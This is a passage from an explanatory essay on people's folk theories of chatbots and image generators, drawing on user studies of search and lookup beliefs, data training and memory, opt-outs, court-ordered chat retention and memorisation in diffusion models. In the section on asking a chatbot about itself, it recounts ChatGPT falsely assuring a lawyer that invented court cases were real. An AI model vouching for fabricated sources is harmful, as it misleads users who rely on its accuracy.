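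Almost every student had a method for writing prompts, and the methods contradicted each other. Some wrote as much detail as possible, believing that a detailed question gets a detailed answer. Others split a task into short questions because they thought a long prompt makes the system miss things. Some addressed Copilot as they would a person. The students had learned these methods mainly by trial and error, and sometimes from friends or social media. Nobody mentioned guidance from chatbot companies.

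When Copilot gave a poor answer, the students frequently blamed their own wording. A user who always blames the prompt will not count any bad answer as evidence against their theory of the system. Many also believed that Copilot would give the same response to the same question later if its sources had not changed. This belief follows from the lookup theory. A user could disprove it by asking twice, since Copilot normally chooses its words partly at random, but people seldom repeat a question they think has been answered.

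### What people import from search engines

The students in this study most often compared Copilot to a search engine. They thought that it took a prompt, ran a web search and summarised the results. They agreed that it chose mainly by popularity, but they meant different things by this. Some meant the top search results or the pages with the most clicks. One thought that Copilot repeated whatever most of its sources contained, and another thought that earlier users' ratings had taught it which answers people liked.

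The last two ideas are partly right about the language model, though the students were thinking of search. A model is more likely to repeat statements that occur often in its training text, which is one reason popular errors can turn up in its answers. People's preferences between answers also shape a model, but only through further training.

When the students compared Copilot to search, they also carried over their old suspicions about search. Several wondered whether companies had paid for their websites to appear among Copilot's links. Many assumed that Microsoft would favour its own pages, but they minded this much less than advertising, and one called it "just basic business". These are guesses about motives, like the belief that Instagram favours celebrities because they bring in money. They show that a borrowed theory can be useful, because it is sensible to ask who benefits from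 a recommendation whether or not the answer came from a search.

The comparison also determined what the students counted as AI. Most were puzzled when the interviewer asked how AI might help them find cafés on Instagram, because they thought of the "algorithm" behind a social media feed as something other than AI. One complained that she had to tell Copilot everything, while TikTok already knew what she watched and which places she followed. Because users don't always see feeds and chatbots as related, years of using feeds may inform their theories of chatbots less than one would expect.

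The sample was small and young, and 17 of the 20 participants were women. The choice of Copilot also favoured the search theory, because it shows messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" before it answers. The interviewer had also introduced it by asking for the day's weather. Without these cues, participants might have compared the chatbot to other things.

### What undergraduates expected in 2024

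The lookup theory leads to definite predictions, some of which proved wrong in a survey of 568 American undergraduates. Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025), in *GenAI-101*, gave the students 14 multiple-choice questions on how generative AI works and asked how likely a chatbot was to do each of 17 tasks correctly. They had put the same tasks to three common chatbots five times each in March 2024. They counted a student's rating on a five-point scale as an overestimate if it was more than one point above the chatbots' measured performance.

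One task was to name the winner of the 2024 Super Bowl, the American football final played that February. Forty-four per cent of the students who mainly used the free version of ChatGPT rated it highly likely to succeed. That version ran on a model called GPT-3.5, which had no information about the result because it had finished training before the game and had no internet access. The students' expectation would make sense if ChatGPT looked things up, but not if it could only continue text from what it learned earlier. The survey did not ask these students for their reasons, though, and some may have assumed that the model was up to date.

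Students overestimated the chatbots more often than they underestimated them. For each extra unit on the researchers' knowledge scale, the share of tasks students overestimated was about six percentage points lower, after allowing for their subject and other differences. Frequent users knew slightly more about the technology, but they overestimated slightly more than less frequent users with equal knowledge. The survey measured everything at one time, so it does not establish that teaching people more would correct their estimates.

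Technical knowledge brought its own bias, with computer science students underestimating the chatbots on 15 per cent of tasks, against about 12 per cent for the others. People can draw false conclusions from the true statement that a chatbot "only predicts the next word", and Lin's objection to the autocomplete slogan applies to experts and novices alike. Rismanchian and colleagues come close to this mistake themselves. They asked students whether a chatbot could list five words that each contain the letter "a" twice, and 84 per cent thought it very likely. The chatbots of early 2024 tended to offer words such as "banana", which has three, and the researchers explain that language models are prediction systems and cannot count. That was a limit of those models, but a chatbot that can write and run a short program can count letters exactly, and it is still predicting words when it writes the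 program.

### What web search has made true

Since 2024 the main chatbots have gained web search and other tools, so the lookup theory now describes them better. The students who expected ChatGPT to know the latest Super Bowl winner would be right about a current version. Seymour and colleagues call the search-engine theory "surprisingly close" to how Copilot works, because Copilot bases its answers on results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

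The product does look something up, as the theory holds, but the model still composes the answer. If someone asks who won last night's match, the search results in the model's context make the winner's name a very probable next word.

Answering questions from retrieved documents works when done well. Lin cites PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads whole scientific papers. It reached 85.2 per cent precision on questions about the research literature, while experts with doctorate-level training scored 73.8 per cent, even with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

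The remaining error is to expect an "exact answer". A database returns an entry as somebody stored it, while a model writes a new passage that may leave out a condition, merge two sources or add a detail that neither contains. One of the students working with Copilot asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, and one of the links led to the website of Sage & Thyme, a training course on how to talk with people in distress. Copilot could not have copied its answer from that page. The student still judged the claims about thyme to be correct because they sounded logical, but began to wonder about them once the link proved irrelevant.

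A product may also answer without searching. Someone who asks for the plot of a famous novel may get a reply from the model's weights alone, in the same tone as one based on six web pages. Users who hold the lookup theory have no reason to ask which kind of answer they received, although the difference matters a great deal for recent events and obscure facts.

The theory also cannot account for answers that nobody had written down before. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes solutions and a separate program scores them. When researchers applied it to 67 mathematical problems, it found the best known solution in most cases and, in several, a better one that no database could have contained.

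### Asking the chatbot about itself

A chatbot generates explanations of itself in the same way as its other answers, so they can be just as wrong, and a user who holds the lookup theory will find this hard to notice. In 2023, lawyers in a New York case, *Mata v. Avianca*, relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to the judge's ruling, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that he could find them in the standard legal databases. He had assumed that ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere and didn't realize it could make them up. Lin mentions the case because courts responded with rules on the use of AI. The case also illustrates why a chatbot's assurances about its own answers are poor evidence. The lawyer's question added no new evidence to the context, which already presented the cases as genuine, so ChatGPT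 was likely to confirm them.

The same limit applies to questions about reasons. If a chatbot recommends a café and the user asks why, the model writes a plausible reason, such as good reviews and a short walk from the museum. The context may contain the reviews, which the user could then check, but it contains no record of the calculations that made this café's name more probable than another's.

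A chatbot can answer some questions about itself more reliably than others. It can usually report what is in its context, such as which web page it has just read. It is less reliable on whether it searched at all, and the message that the software displays during a search is better evidence. The model also has no access to the provider's servers, so it can't check what the company stores. A reply such as "I don't keep any of your data" may reflect an old help page in its training text or a lack of notes in its context. The product's settings and privacy notice are better evidence.

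It is uncertain how often people ask such questions. None of the 20 students who used Copilot in the study asked it how it generated its responses or what would happen to their data, even though the interviewers had declined to answer questions about how it worked. The sessions were short and the tasks were about food and travel, so people may behave differently at home, particularly after an answer that surprises or worries them.

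People can form theories even from a chatbot's denials. One student thought that Copilot had taken a side in a news story. When it would not acknowledge having a position, the student did not believe it and concluded that the AI was not allowed to give its opinion, "so he just sneaks in an article" that might reflect it. More likely, the search had returned an article with a political leaning and the model had summarised it, while its training steered it away from claiming opinions. The student had correctly noticed a slant and a rule against stating views, but connected them by supposing that the chatbot was trying to get round the rule.

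## What do people think happens to what they type?

People regard their conversations with chatbots as fairly private. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 per cent of survey respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered it more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text or phone conversations.

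A user can understand how a chatbot answers without knowing what happens to the question afterwards. Someone who correctly believes that ChatGPT predicts words may still think that closing a chat deletes it. Users can examine the answer but not the chat log, the notes in a memory feature or the training of a later model, so they have to guess about these from other services they know, the wording of settings and their opinion of the company.

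### A rating or a lesson

Zhang and colleagues also asked their 19 interviewees how OpenAI used conversations to improve ChatGPT. Eight saw their input as a quality signal. They believed OpenAI used it to judge how satisfied people were with an answer, and that ChatGPT gradually learned to give more answers like the popular ones. Some thought their questions also served as an index, so that ChatGPT could respond to similar questions with answers that earlier users had liked. Ten others saw their input as training data that could affect what ChatGPT told other people. The last participant gave no clear answer.

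The quality-signal theory resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train models on people's preferences between answers. But a preference is of little use without the question being answered, so developers train on the question too, and a later model may memorise and repeat its contents. People who hold the theory can miss this risk because they see a message as a grade for ChatGPT's work, and a grade contains nothing to repeat. One participant who held it could not see how the zip code in her prompt could play any part in future answers.

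The training-data theory is closer to what happens. Half of the ten people who held it had technical backgrounds. The others could not describe the process but expected ChatGPT to reuse their information. Two of the ten, however, thought training changed their own personal model. One had noticed ChatGPT's answers improving during a conversation, which the growing context explains without any training. The other hesitated to share her account because she thought other people's messages would spoil her model's training.

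*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, found the same uncertainty. Told about a setting that stops training on conversations, one participant was unsure whether the information "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Training on chats changes a model that serves everyone. Personalization usually comes from the current conversation and stored notes.

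Only three of the 19 people whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed mentioned memorisation before the interviewer did, and all three saw their input as training data. The interviewers then explained the risk to the other 16. Four became more worried, and three of those said they might change what they shared. The four were three of the seven remaining people who held the training-data theory and one of the eight who held the quality-signal theory. These numbers are very small, but they fit the idea that people take in a warning more easily if it makes sense within their theory.

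Of those who stayed calm, eight said that they had shared nothing sensitive or that nobody could connect it to them. Three found the risk too abstract to imagine. Two thought that a stranger who received their details would not know whether they were true. These two had a point, because chatbots often invent personal details, but that uncertainty would not protect them from someone who already knew enough about them to check.

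### What models have memorised

Researchers can measure memorisation by giving a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Zhang and colleagues base their account of the risk on research by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini's team recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages came from only one document in the training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), the team estimated that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training text. Larger models memorised more, and models were more likely to reproduce a passage if it occurred many times in the training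 data or if the prompt contained more of it.

By this measure, a single mention of someone's illness is much less likely to reappear than a paragraph the same person pastes into every chat. But the experiments used text from the public web, and the researchers knew which text the models had trained on. Nobody outside a chatbot company can run the same test on its users' chats. The companies also try to prevent memorisation. OpenAI states that it reduces the personal information in its data before training. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the company has also installed a filter that blocks the reproduction of protected books and news articles, though such a filter would not recognise a private letter.

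The closest example of a leak that came up in the interviews involved a participant who had installed Copilot, a programming assistant, in his code editor. When he typed a classmate's name, Copilot added the classmate's school ID number. The number might have come from public code in the training data or from another file open on his computer, so the incident does not show that one user's conversation reached another user through training.

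None of these studies documents such a case for a chatbot. A participant in Kwesi and colleagues' survey feared that her words would turn up in other people's sessions "no matter what I do". Such a leak was technically possible, but it would be hard to notice. The stranger who received the words would probably not know that they came from a real person, and the person who wrote them would not see them.

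Chats have reached strangers in simpler ways. In March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Zhang and colleagues studied a collection of 50,496 ChatGPT conversations that people shared through the browser extension ShareGPT between December 2022 and March 2023. Many of these people may not have expected their chats to appear on a public website. An automated tool found possible personal details in about 30,000 of the conversations, including details about people other than the user. Researchers and open-source developers later used the collection to train other models, so these chats became training data for organisations the users had never dealt with, by a route that neither theory of training includes.

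### The opt-out in 2023 and now

A training opt-out is a setting that tells the provider not to train future models on a user's conversations. ChatGPT had one in 2023, but 14 of Zhang and colleagues' 19 interviewees had not heard of it. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports similar results from a larger British survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of 906 people who used chatbots at least once a week. Just over half (53.8 per cent) did not know whether their input could train a model, 35.8 per cent knew that it could, and 10.5 per cent believed that it did not. Only 14.1 per cent knew that they could opt out, and 76.5 per cent were unsure whether they could.

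In August 2023, when Zhang and colleagues asked their interviewees to find out how to opt out of ChatGPT training, all but one found a switch in the settings. But the switch also turned off chat history, so people who wanted to keep their old conversations had to let OpenAI train on new ones. Four participants rejected the switch for this reason and a fifth hesitated. OpenAI also had a form that stopped training without affecting chat history, but it was linked from a help article and no participant found it. The researchers call this design a dark pattern, meaning an interface that steers users toward choices that serve the provider.

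OpenAI has since separated the two settings, so users can now turn off "Improve the model for everyone" and keep their history, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The default depends on the type of account. OpenAI does not train on business, university or healthcare workspaces by default, but the switch is on by default for personal accounts, including the paid Plus and Pro plans. One of the 2023 interviewees had assumed that paying for ChatGPT meant OpenAI would not train on his chats.

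Six of the 2023 interviewees had expected to opt out one conversation at a time, as with a browser's private mode. ChatGPT's temporary chats now work roughly this way. OpenAI does not train on them, and they do not appear in the history or add to memory. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. A temporary chat can draw on existing memories unless the user turns off personalisation at the start.

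The current opt-out has exceptions that a user could hardly guess from the switch:

- If a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.
- Voice mode has a separate setting for training, and so does the additional material that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, takes from a user's coding environment.
- OpenAI may use sessions in its special access programme for sensitive cybersecurity work even when the switch is off.

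The rating exception is particularly easy to trigger by accident. Someone who sees input as a quality signal would expect clicking "thumbs down" to send only a rating of that answer. But a user who has opted out and clicks it on a poor answer about a divorce may share everything they wrote about the divorce.

### Where people think the memory is

Memory features came after people's theories of training, so people have had less time to form ideas about them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, none older than 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, here means that the product retrieves its stored notes.) This team, which did not run the 2023 interviews, found that participants thought about memory in four ways.

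A substantial group believed that memory lasted for one chat. One of them said it exists "in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". This accurately describes the context, and it accurately described chatbots as a whole before they had memory features. When the model keeps following a mistaken instruction, people with this theory start a new chat to reset it. This is useful, but the new chat may still contain notes from earlier ones. A user who believes that closing the window erases everything has no reason to look for the notes or delete them.

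Others thought memory added to the model's training. One wondered whether the provider relabelled old chats and fed them into the model, and worried that this had been happening from the beginning. People with this theory fear that private information will become a permanent part of a system that everyone uses. They combine two real processes. The provider may train on the same conversation, but the memory notes are stored outside the model, and the user can delete them.

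A third group, often with some technical knowledge, saw memory as active summarising. One participant suggested that the model analyses a conversation, extracts the points it needs to remember and puts them in a separate "memory". This is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories work. Another described the product as adding each new message to the earlier ones, which is how context works within one chat.

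The remaining participants said they did not know. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory feature, and another thought the term referred to uploading a document. Even a participant who worked in AI research had never used the feature. Like the people who called ChatGPT "magic", these participants made fewer errors than some who gave detailed answers.

Active summarising is the most accurate of these theories, but it leaves open who decides what to save. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined this using ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated for research in February 2026, which contained 7,051 saved memory entries from 766 users. A program searched the user's message before each entry for a request such as "remember this", in several languages and allowing for misspellings, and found one in fewer than 5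 per cent of cases. The method could miss an unusually worded request, but probably not often enough to change the result. OpenAI's help page at the time told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", and they could delete entries, but ChatGPT usually chose what to save.

The researchers used a language model to sort the entries, and it classified 41 per cent as containing health information. Most of these entries recorded background such as age or occupation, and a smaller number recorded diagnoses or the names of clinics, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Zaman and Hoque also observed that notes could make a passing complaint sound permanent, for example by describing a cough and an evening fever as something the user "experiences". A user who mentioned the cough once in February might still get advice for a chronic illness in June.

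ChatGPT sometimes displays a notice when it saves a memory, but in the researchers' tests the notice did not always appear. Their figures describe an older version of the feature. OpenAI has since introduced a background process it calls "dreaming", which combines information from many conversations. This change makes the summarising theory more accurate and gives users even fewer chances to notice that a memory has been saved.

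People who think of memory as training may also change the wrong setting. OpenAI states that memory and model training have separate settings. Turning off training leaves saved notes in place, and turning off memory does not stop OpenAI from training on new chats.

### Chatbots with add-ons

Some chatbot conversations go to more than one company, because a chatbot may have add-ons that search for hotels, read a calendar or use another service. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people in the United States to book a hotel in New York with two chatbots. Google's Gemini used Google Hotels, an add-on from the same company, while OpenAI's ChatGPT used one from the travel site Expedia. Participants gave made-up personal details and stopped before the final booking step. They then drew where they thought the information had gone.

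For Gemini, the drawings followed four patterns:

| Role of the chatbot | Where the information goes | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Key player | The chatbot collects it, runs the booking and passes it to Google | 4 |
| Medium | The chatbot is a window through which Google receives it and deals with the hotel service | 4 |
| Representation | The chatbot and Google are the same thing | 4 |
| Agent | The chatbot passes it straight to the hotel service, and Google as a company does not appear | 9 |

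For ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew the agent pattern, with information going from the user to ChatGPT and then to Expedia. This simpler picture coincided with greater trust, as twenty participants had privacy concerns about Gemini and only five had any about ChatGPT. The difference surprised the researchers, since earlier work had found that people usually worry more when a second company is involved. They suggest that the Expedia logo helped by showing participants a familiar company doing a job they understood. Most participants did not notice the Google Hotels logo, or saw it as just another part of Google.

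The simplicity of the picture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Eight of the nine people who also drew the agent pattern for Gemini were still worried about Gemini. Participants' views of the companies may have mattered more, since several talked about Google's history with personal data. One said Google stored users' data and used it "to sell us more stuff". The tasks also differed. Gemini seemed to make the booking itself, while ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish.

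Wang and colleagues point out that the simpler model was not more accurate, and consider all four models incomplete or wrong. The agent drawing leaves out OpenAI, although OpenAI runs ChatGPT and keeps the chat log. One participant felt safe because Expedia handled the booking, but overlooked that OpenAI received the whole conversation. The add-on made Expedia an additional recipient.

### What the companies do with chats

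The main chatbot companies have moved towards training on personal conversations unless the user objects. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of developers' privacy policies, reports that Anthropic announced a change to this system in August 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft also train on personal chats and offer ways to opt out. Google and Meta stated that they could train on conversations with their chatbots, but their policies gave no clear way to opt out. People with ordinary accounts in 2025 could therefore reasonably start by assuming that "they train on everything", but not that a company would ask first.

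The companies differ more in the kinds of material they use. Google, OpenAI and Amazon say they may train on files users upload, whereas Microsoft excludes the contents of files. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft may train on uploaded images, although Microsoft says it tries to remove personal data and blur faces first. A user who has learned one company's rules can easily be wrong about another's, and 28.8 per cent of the people in Kwesi and colleagues' survey used more than one chatbot for emotional support.

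Deleting a chat usually removes it from the chat log and keeps it out of future training, but does not affect models already trained on it, chats that Google's human reviewers have seen, or copies that a provider keeps for security or legal reasons. Two of the 2023 interviewees worried that OpenAI did not delete data completely. In Kwesi and colleagues' survey, one person compared chatbots with Facebook, where "I can't make them delete their copy". These suspicions are too broad to describe ordinary deletion, but they are accurate for the exceptions above.

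Human review also worried some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed in 2023. One kept phone numbers and addresses out of her chats so that reviewers could not trace her. This was sensible, since staff and contractors can read some chats, and OpenAI advises people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside workers read millions of conversations without consent. The court has yet to decide whether the company's disclosures were adequate, but the suit suggests that at least some users did not expect anyone to read their chats.

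Other interviewees in 2023 trusted OpenAI because they did not think it would sell their data or use it for marketing. OpenAI still says it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. But ChatGPT shows advertisements in some places, with separate settings for personalising them, so one reason for that trust is now weaker.

Some users also overestimate how much the law protects them. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research in which many people believed that rules such as HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, covered what they told a chatbot. HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle records for them, so it protects a diagnosis in a doctor's files but usually not the same diagnosis typed into a personal ChatGPT account.

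### Deleted chats in a lawsuit

In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its records of ChatGPT conversations, including chats that users had deleted. Most users would not have expected this even if they had read OpenAI's policy accurately. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had told its users. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, along with many business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models, but exempted Enterprise and university accounts.

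Many users learned of this only when OpenAI explained it in June. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes a post on X, viewed more than a million times, whose author was astonished that "deleted" chats were being saved for a judge.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October it reported that it still held some data from April to September 2025 in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It described the order as an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. OpenAI was a party to the dispute, and its account is slanted against the publishers' demand. Even so, someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 and saw it disappear from the screen could not tell that a copy remained.

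Chats also left the company because of the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the publishers sought 20 million conversations, which OpenAI had sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and hand over only those, but the magistrate judge refused. On 5 January, Berg's *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (2026) reported that a district judge had upheld the order for the whole anonymised sample. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he also rejected the argument that this would invade users' privacy. In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million records of ChatGPT's output.

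Because the sample was random, it could include conversations unrelated to newspapers, such as one about an illness or a marriage. Anonymising protects people by removing names and account details, but it works less well when the story itself identifies the person, as when someone describes an unusual job in a small town. Any particular chat was unlikely to be among the 20 million.

Hardly any folk theories of chatbots account for how a court could affect what happens to users' chats. The fears from 2023 that Zhang and colleagues list involve OpenAI's staff, marketing, third parties and incomplete deletion. One person in Kwesi and colleagues' survey worried that chats could become "subject to scrutiny in a court of law". A company in a lawsuit may also have to keep chats that its users want deleted. The publishers in the New York Times copyright case have asked the judge to punish OpenAI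 for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

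## What do people think image generators do with existing pictures?

Many people think that an image generator finds existing pictures and joins parts of them into a new one. This resembles the theory that a chatbot looks up its answers, but it also raises a moral objection, because the pictures belong to somebody. An artist who believes this about the generator will think that every image it makes contains other people's property.

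### Search and mixture

Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 35 visitors to a public science event at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland in 2022, when image generators had just become popular. Most were students, and about a third had tried a generator. The survey asked them to explain in their own words how such a system works. Twenty-one (60 per cent) had no strong understanding, and many of these wrote only that it "generates" images from keywords.

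The most common theory among the others was that the system retrieves pictures from a database or the web. Thirteen people mentioned something like a search engine, 11 said that the system combines existing pictures, and some said both. One person thought the system would make a picture of a cat on a table by taking a photo of a vase on a table and replacing the vase with a photo of a cat. Only four people clearly distinguished training from generating. The generator did have access to millions of pictures during training, and people who miss this distinction can easily assume that it still looks them up whenever it makes a new one.

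This was a small survey at a single event, and one researcher classified the answers. But Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, a study of 17 artists and hobbyists, 14 of whom had already used an image generator. Ten of the 17 agreed that they understood the inner workings of these tools. But in their explanations, five described software that searches for online images and combines them, and another five described software that retrieves results from an existing dataset.

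Experience with image generators did not seem to help people understand them. Four of the five participants who had used generators at least ten times held one of these two theories, while none of the three who had never used one did. The sample is too small to show that using a generator makes people more likely to hold these theories, but the result fits the polls on chatbots, in which regular users knew little more than anyone else.

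Like the students who used Copilot, participants also tended to blame their own prompts for disappointing pictures, and one said that the AI "has tried its best". But the same prompt can produce a better picture on a second attempt.

Explanations meant to help can also suggest that generators make collages. Liu and colleagues built a short comic-style lesson on how generators work. In an early version, learners clicked on dots in a picture of a living room to read about the sofa, the rug and the coffee table. The researchers changed the design after computer vision experts warned that it might imply the system deals with one object at a time, when it actually learns patterns across a huge number of pictures.

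### "Stitched corpses"

For *Confrontation or Acceptance*, Zhang and Li (2024) interviewed 20 first-year students at a Chinese art college. Eight believed that AI copies patches of its training pictures into a new work, an idea the paper records as "stitched corpses". These students strongly opposed AI-generated work because they thought it immoral to piece together different artists' creations mechanically. One also argued that a picture whose parts resemble different works cannot have a style of its own.

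The other 12 thought AI learns patterns, such as typical strokes or arrangements of pixels, and uses them to make something new. This is much closer to how diffusion models work. But 16 of the 20 students thought the picture appeared in one go, and only four described a gradual process that turns noise into a picture. So at least eight of the 12 who were roughly right about learning misunderstood how the picture is generated.

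The students disagreed about whether making collages would count as creative. Six said that AI cannot be creative because it only assembles pieces of other works. Five saw some creativity in the way it integrates, collages and trims existing styles, since the results gave artists new ideas for composition and colour. Human artists make collages too, so the theory alone is not enough to determine whether the result is art.

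All 20 students believed that developers train AI on artworks without permission. One had often seen LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a generator to a particular style, used to imitate a painter without the painter's consent. The sample came from one college, and Zhang and Li suspect that students who disliked AI were less willing to take part, so the study cannot show how common the collage theory is among art students.

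### Explaining a strange picture

People also form theories from the pictures themselves. In *How Do People Develop Folk Theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, Di Lodovico, Torrielli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about why Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had produced particular results. The participants' explanations varied widely. Some seemed specific to image generators, and some ascribed "mental states" to the model.

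The researchers found that people form theories both inductively and deductively. Someone reasoning inductively might notice that every "doctor" in a series of pictures is a man and infer that the training pictures mostly showed male doctors. Someone reasoning deductively might start from the idea that computers search databases and explain an odd picture as a bad match. Inductive reasoning can go wrong when someone has seen too few pictures or is misled by a single striking one. Deductive reasoning can preserve a wrong theory, because almost any picture can be explained as a good or bad match.

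In a related study, *How do people experience the images created by generative artificial intelligence?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and colleagues (2025) showed each of 20 people 20 Stable Diffusion images. Each image came with heat maps of the areas that mattered most for particular words in the prompt. Participants tended to find the images either stereotypical or strange. Many felt uneasy when they could not explain why something looked as it did, and they coped by belittling the system or themselves, or by crediting the system with superior powers.

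The collage theory may be a more comfortable explanation. If a hand has six fingers, as hands in early generated pictures often did, someone can conclude that the system joined the pieces badly. The model had actually learned roughly what hands look like, but no reliable rule about the number of fingers. The heat maps could not have corrected the collage theory, because they linked words to areas of the new image and showed nothing about the training pictures.

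### Is there room for the pictures?

An image generator that pasted together pieces of its training pictures would need access to those pictures. People can run Stable Diffusion on a home computer without an internet connection, so the pictures would have to be inside the model. Dividing the model's size by the number of training pictures shows how little room there is for each one.

An early version of Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights, and Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, put its training set at 160 million pictures. If each weight takes up four bytes, a common format, the model occupies 3.56 billion bytes:

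3,560,000,000 bytes ÷ 160,000,000 pictures ≈ 22 bytes per picture

The sentence "A dog sits on the sofa" takes up 22 bytes without its full stop. An uncompressed picture of the size used in training has 512 × 512 points with three colour values each, or 786,432 bytes, about 35,000 times as much. Even compressed to a twentieth of that size, it would be more than 1,700 times too big. The true allowance per picture may be even smaller. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes the same version as trained on LAION-2B, a collection of more than two billion captioned pictures, which would leave less than two bytes for each.

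Stable Diffusion therefore cannot be a collage machine with a complete library inside it. It also has no step for selecting and pasting pieces, because it generates a picture by repeatedly removing noise from the whole image. The collage theory is closer to the truth for some products built around such models. Many let the user upload a picture to alter, and some can search the web for reference material before generating.

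But 22 bytes is only an average, and a model need not divide its capacity equally among pictures. The same 3.56 billion bytes could hold about 4,500 uncompressed pictures. A model that can't store all 160 million could still store a few hundred in detail while learning only general patterns from the rest.

### Pictures that models do reproduce

In 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues looked for pictures that Stable Diffusion had memorised. They chose the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in its training data and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total. The 500 should normally differ, because each image starts from different noise. When at least ten were nearly identical, the team suspected memorisation and compared them with the training data.

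An image counted as a copy if its distance from a training picture was within 0.15. The distance was the square root of the average squared difference between their pixel values, from 0 for identical pictures to 1. Ninety-four images met this standard, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. One was a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which Stable Diffusion reproduced almost exactly when the prompt contained only her name. More than half of the copies were photographs of recognisable people.

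The 109 copies amount to about one in 3,200 of the pictures tested, and the team had chosen those most likely to reappear. Most of the copied pictures had been in the training data at least 100 times. Repetition is not always necessary, since Imagen, a Google model that was not public, reproduced three of 500 unusual pictures that had occurred only once in its training data. The same test on Stable Diffusion found no copies among 10,000 pictures.

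In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) measured how copying depends on the number of training pictures. They trained small diffusion models on collections of different sizes and generated 500 images with each. They counted an image as a copy if its distance from a training picture was at most a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real pictures.

| Pictures in the training set | Copies among 500 generated images |
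|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

A model trained on 100 pictures is thus almost what the art students feared, except that it reproduces whole pictures instead of stitching parts together. Training time also mattered, since training the 1,000-picture model for three times as long raised the number of copies to 24. These models were tiny compared with commercial ones, and their pictures were only 32 pixels wide. The result does not transfer directly to a LoRA trained on a few dozen paintings by one artist, because a LoRA adapts a model that has already learned from millions of other pictures. But the students who worried about LoRAs were worried about a case where copying is more plausible than usual.

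Majhi and Bagchi also tested Stable Diffusion with prompts already known to trigger memorised pictures. Of the 1,826 resulting images, only 39 were pixel-level copies, and these reproduced five different pictures. Memorisation mostly took the form of a shared layout.

Their work also shows how easily people can mistake a resemblance for a copy. A caption describes its picture, so a new image made from the caption will usually look more like that picture than like a random one, even if the model has not memorised it. When the researchers ignored this and compared generated images with random pictures, their test wrongly reported memorisation for 596 of 2,365 pictures. A user who finds a photograph online that resembles a generated image can make the same mistake. Two pictures of a lighthouse at sunset, for example, may look alike because there are few ways to photograph that scene.

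Partial copies can be harder to spot. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, described "template verbatims", in which the model reproduces most of a training picture but changes part of it. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, found examples in Stable Diffusion without a prompt. They added noise to an image, had the model remove it, and repeated the process on each result. In one run of 10,000 rounds, the image settled into a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 rounds, and later into a room with a white couch.

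A reverse image search traced both rooms to online shops that place different artworks on the wall of the same room. The shops, not the model, had made the collage. The model had probably seen each room so often that it memorised the furniture, while the art kept changing.

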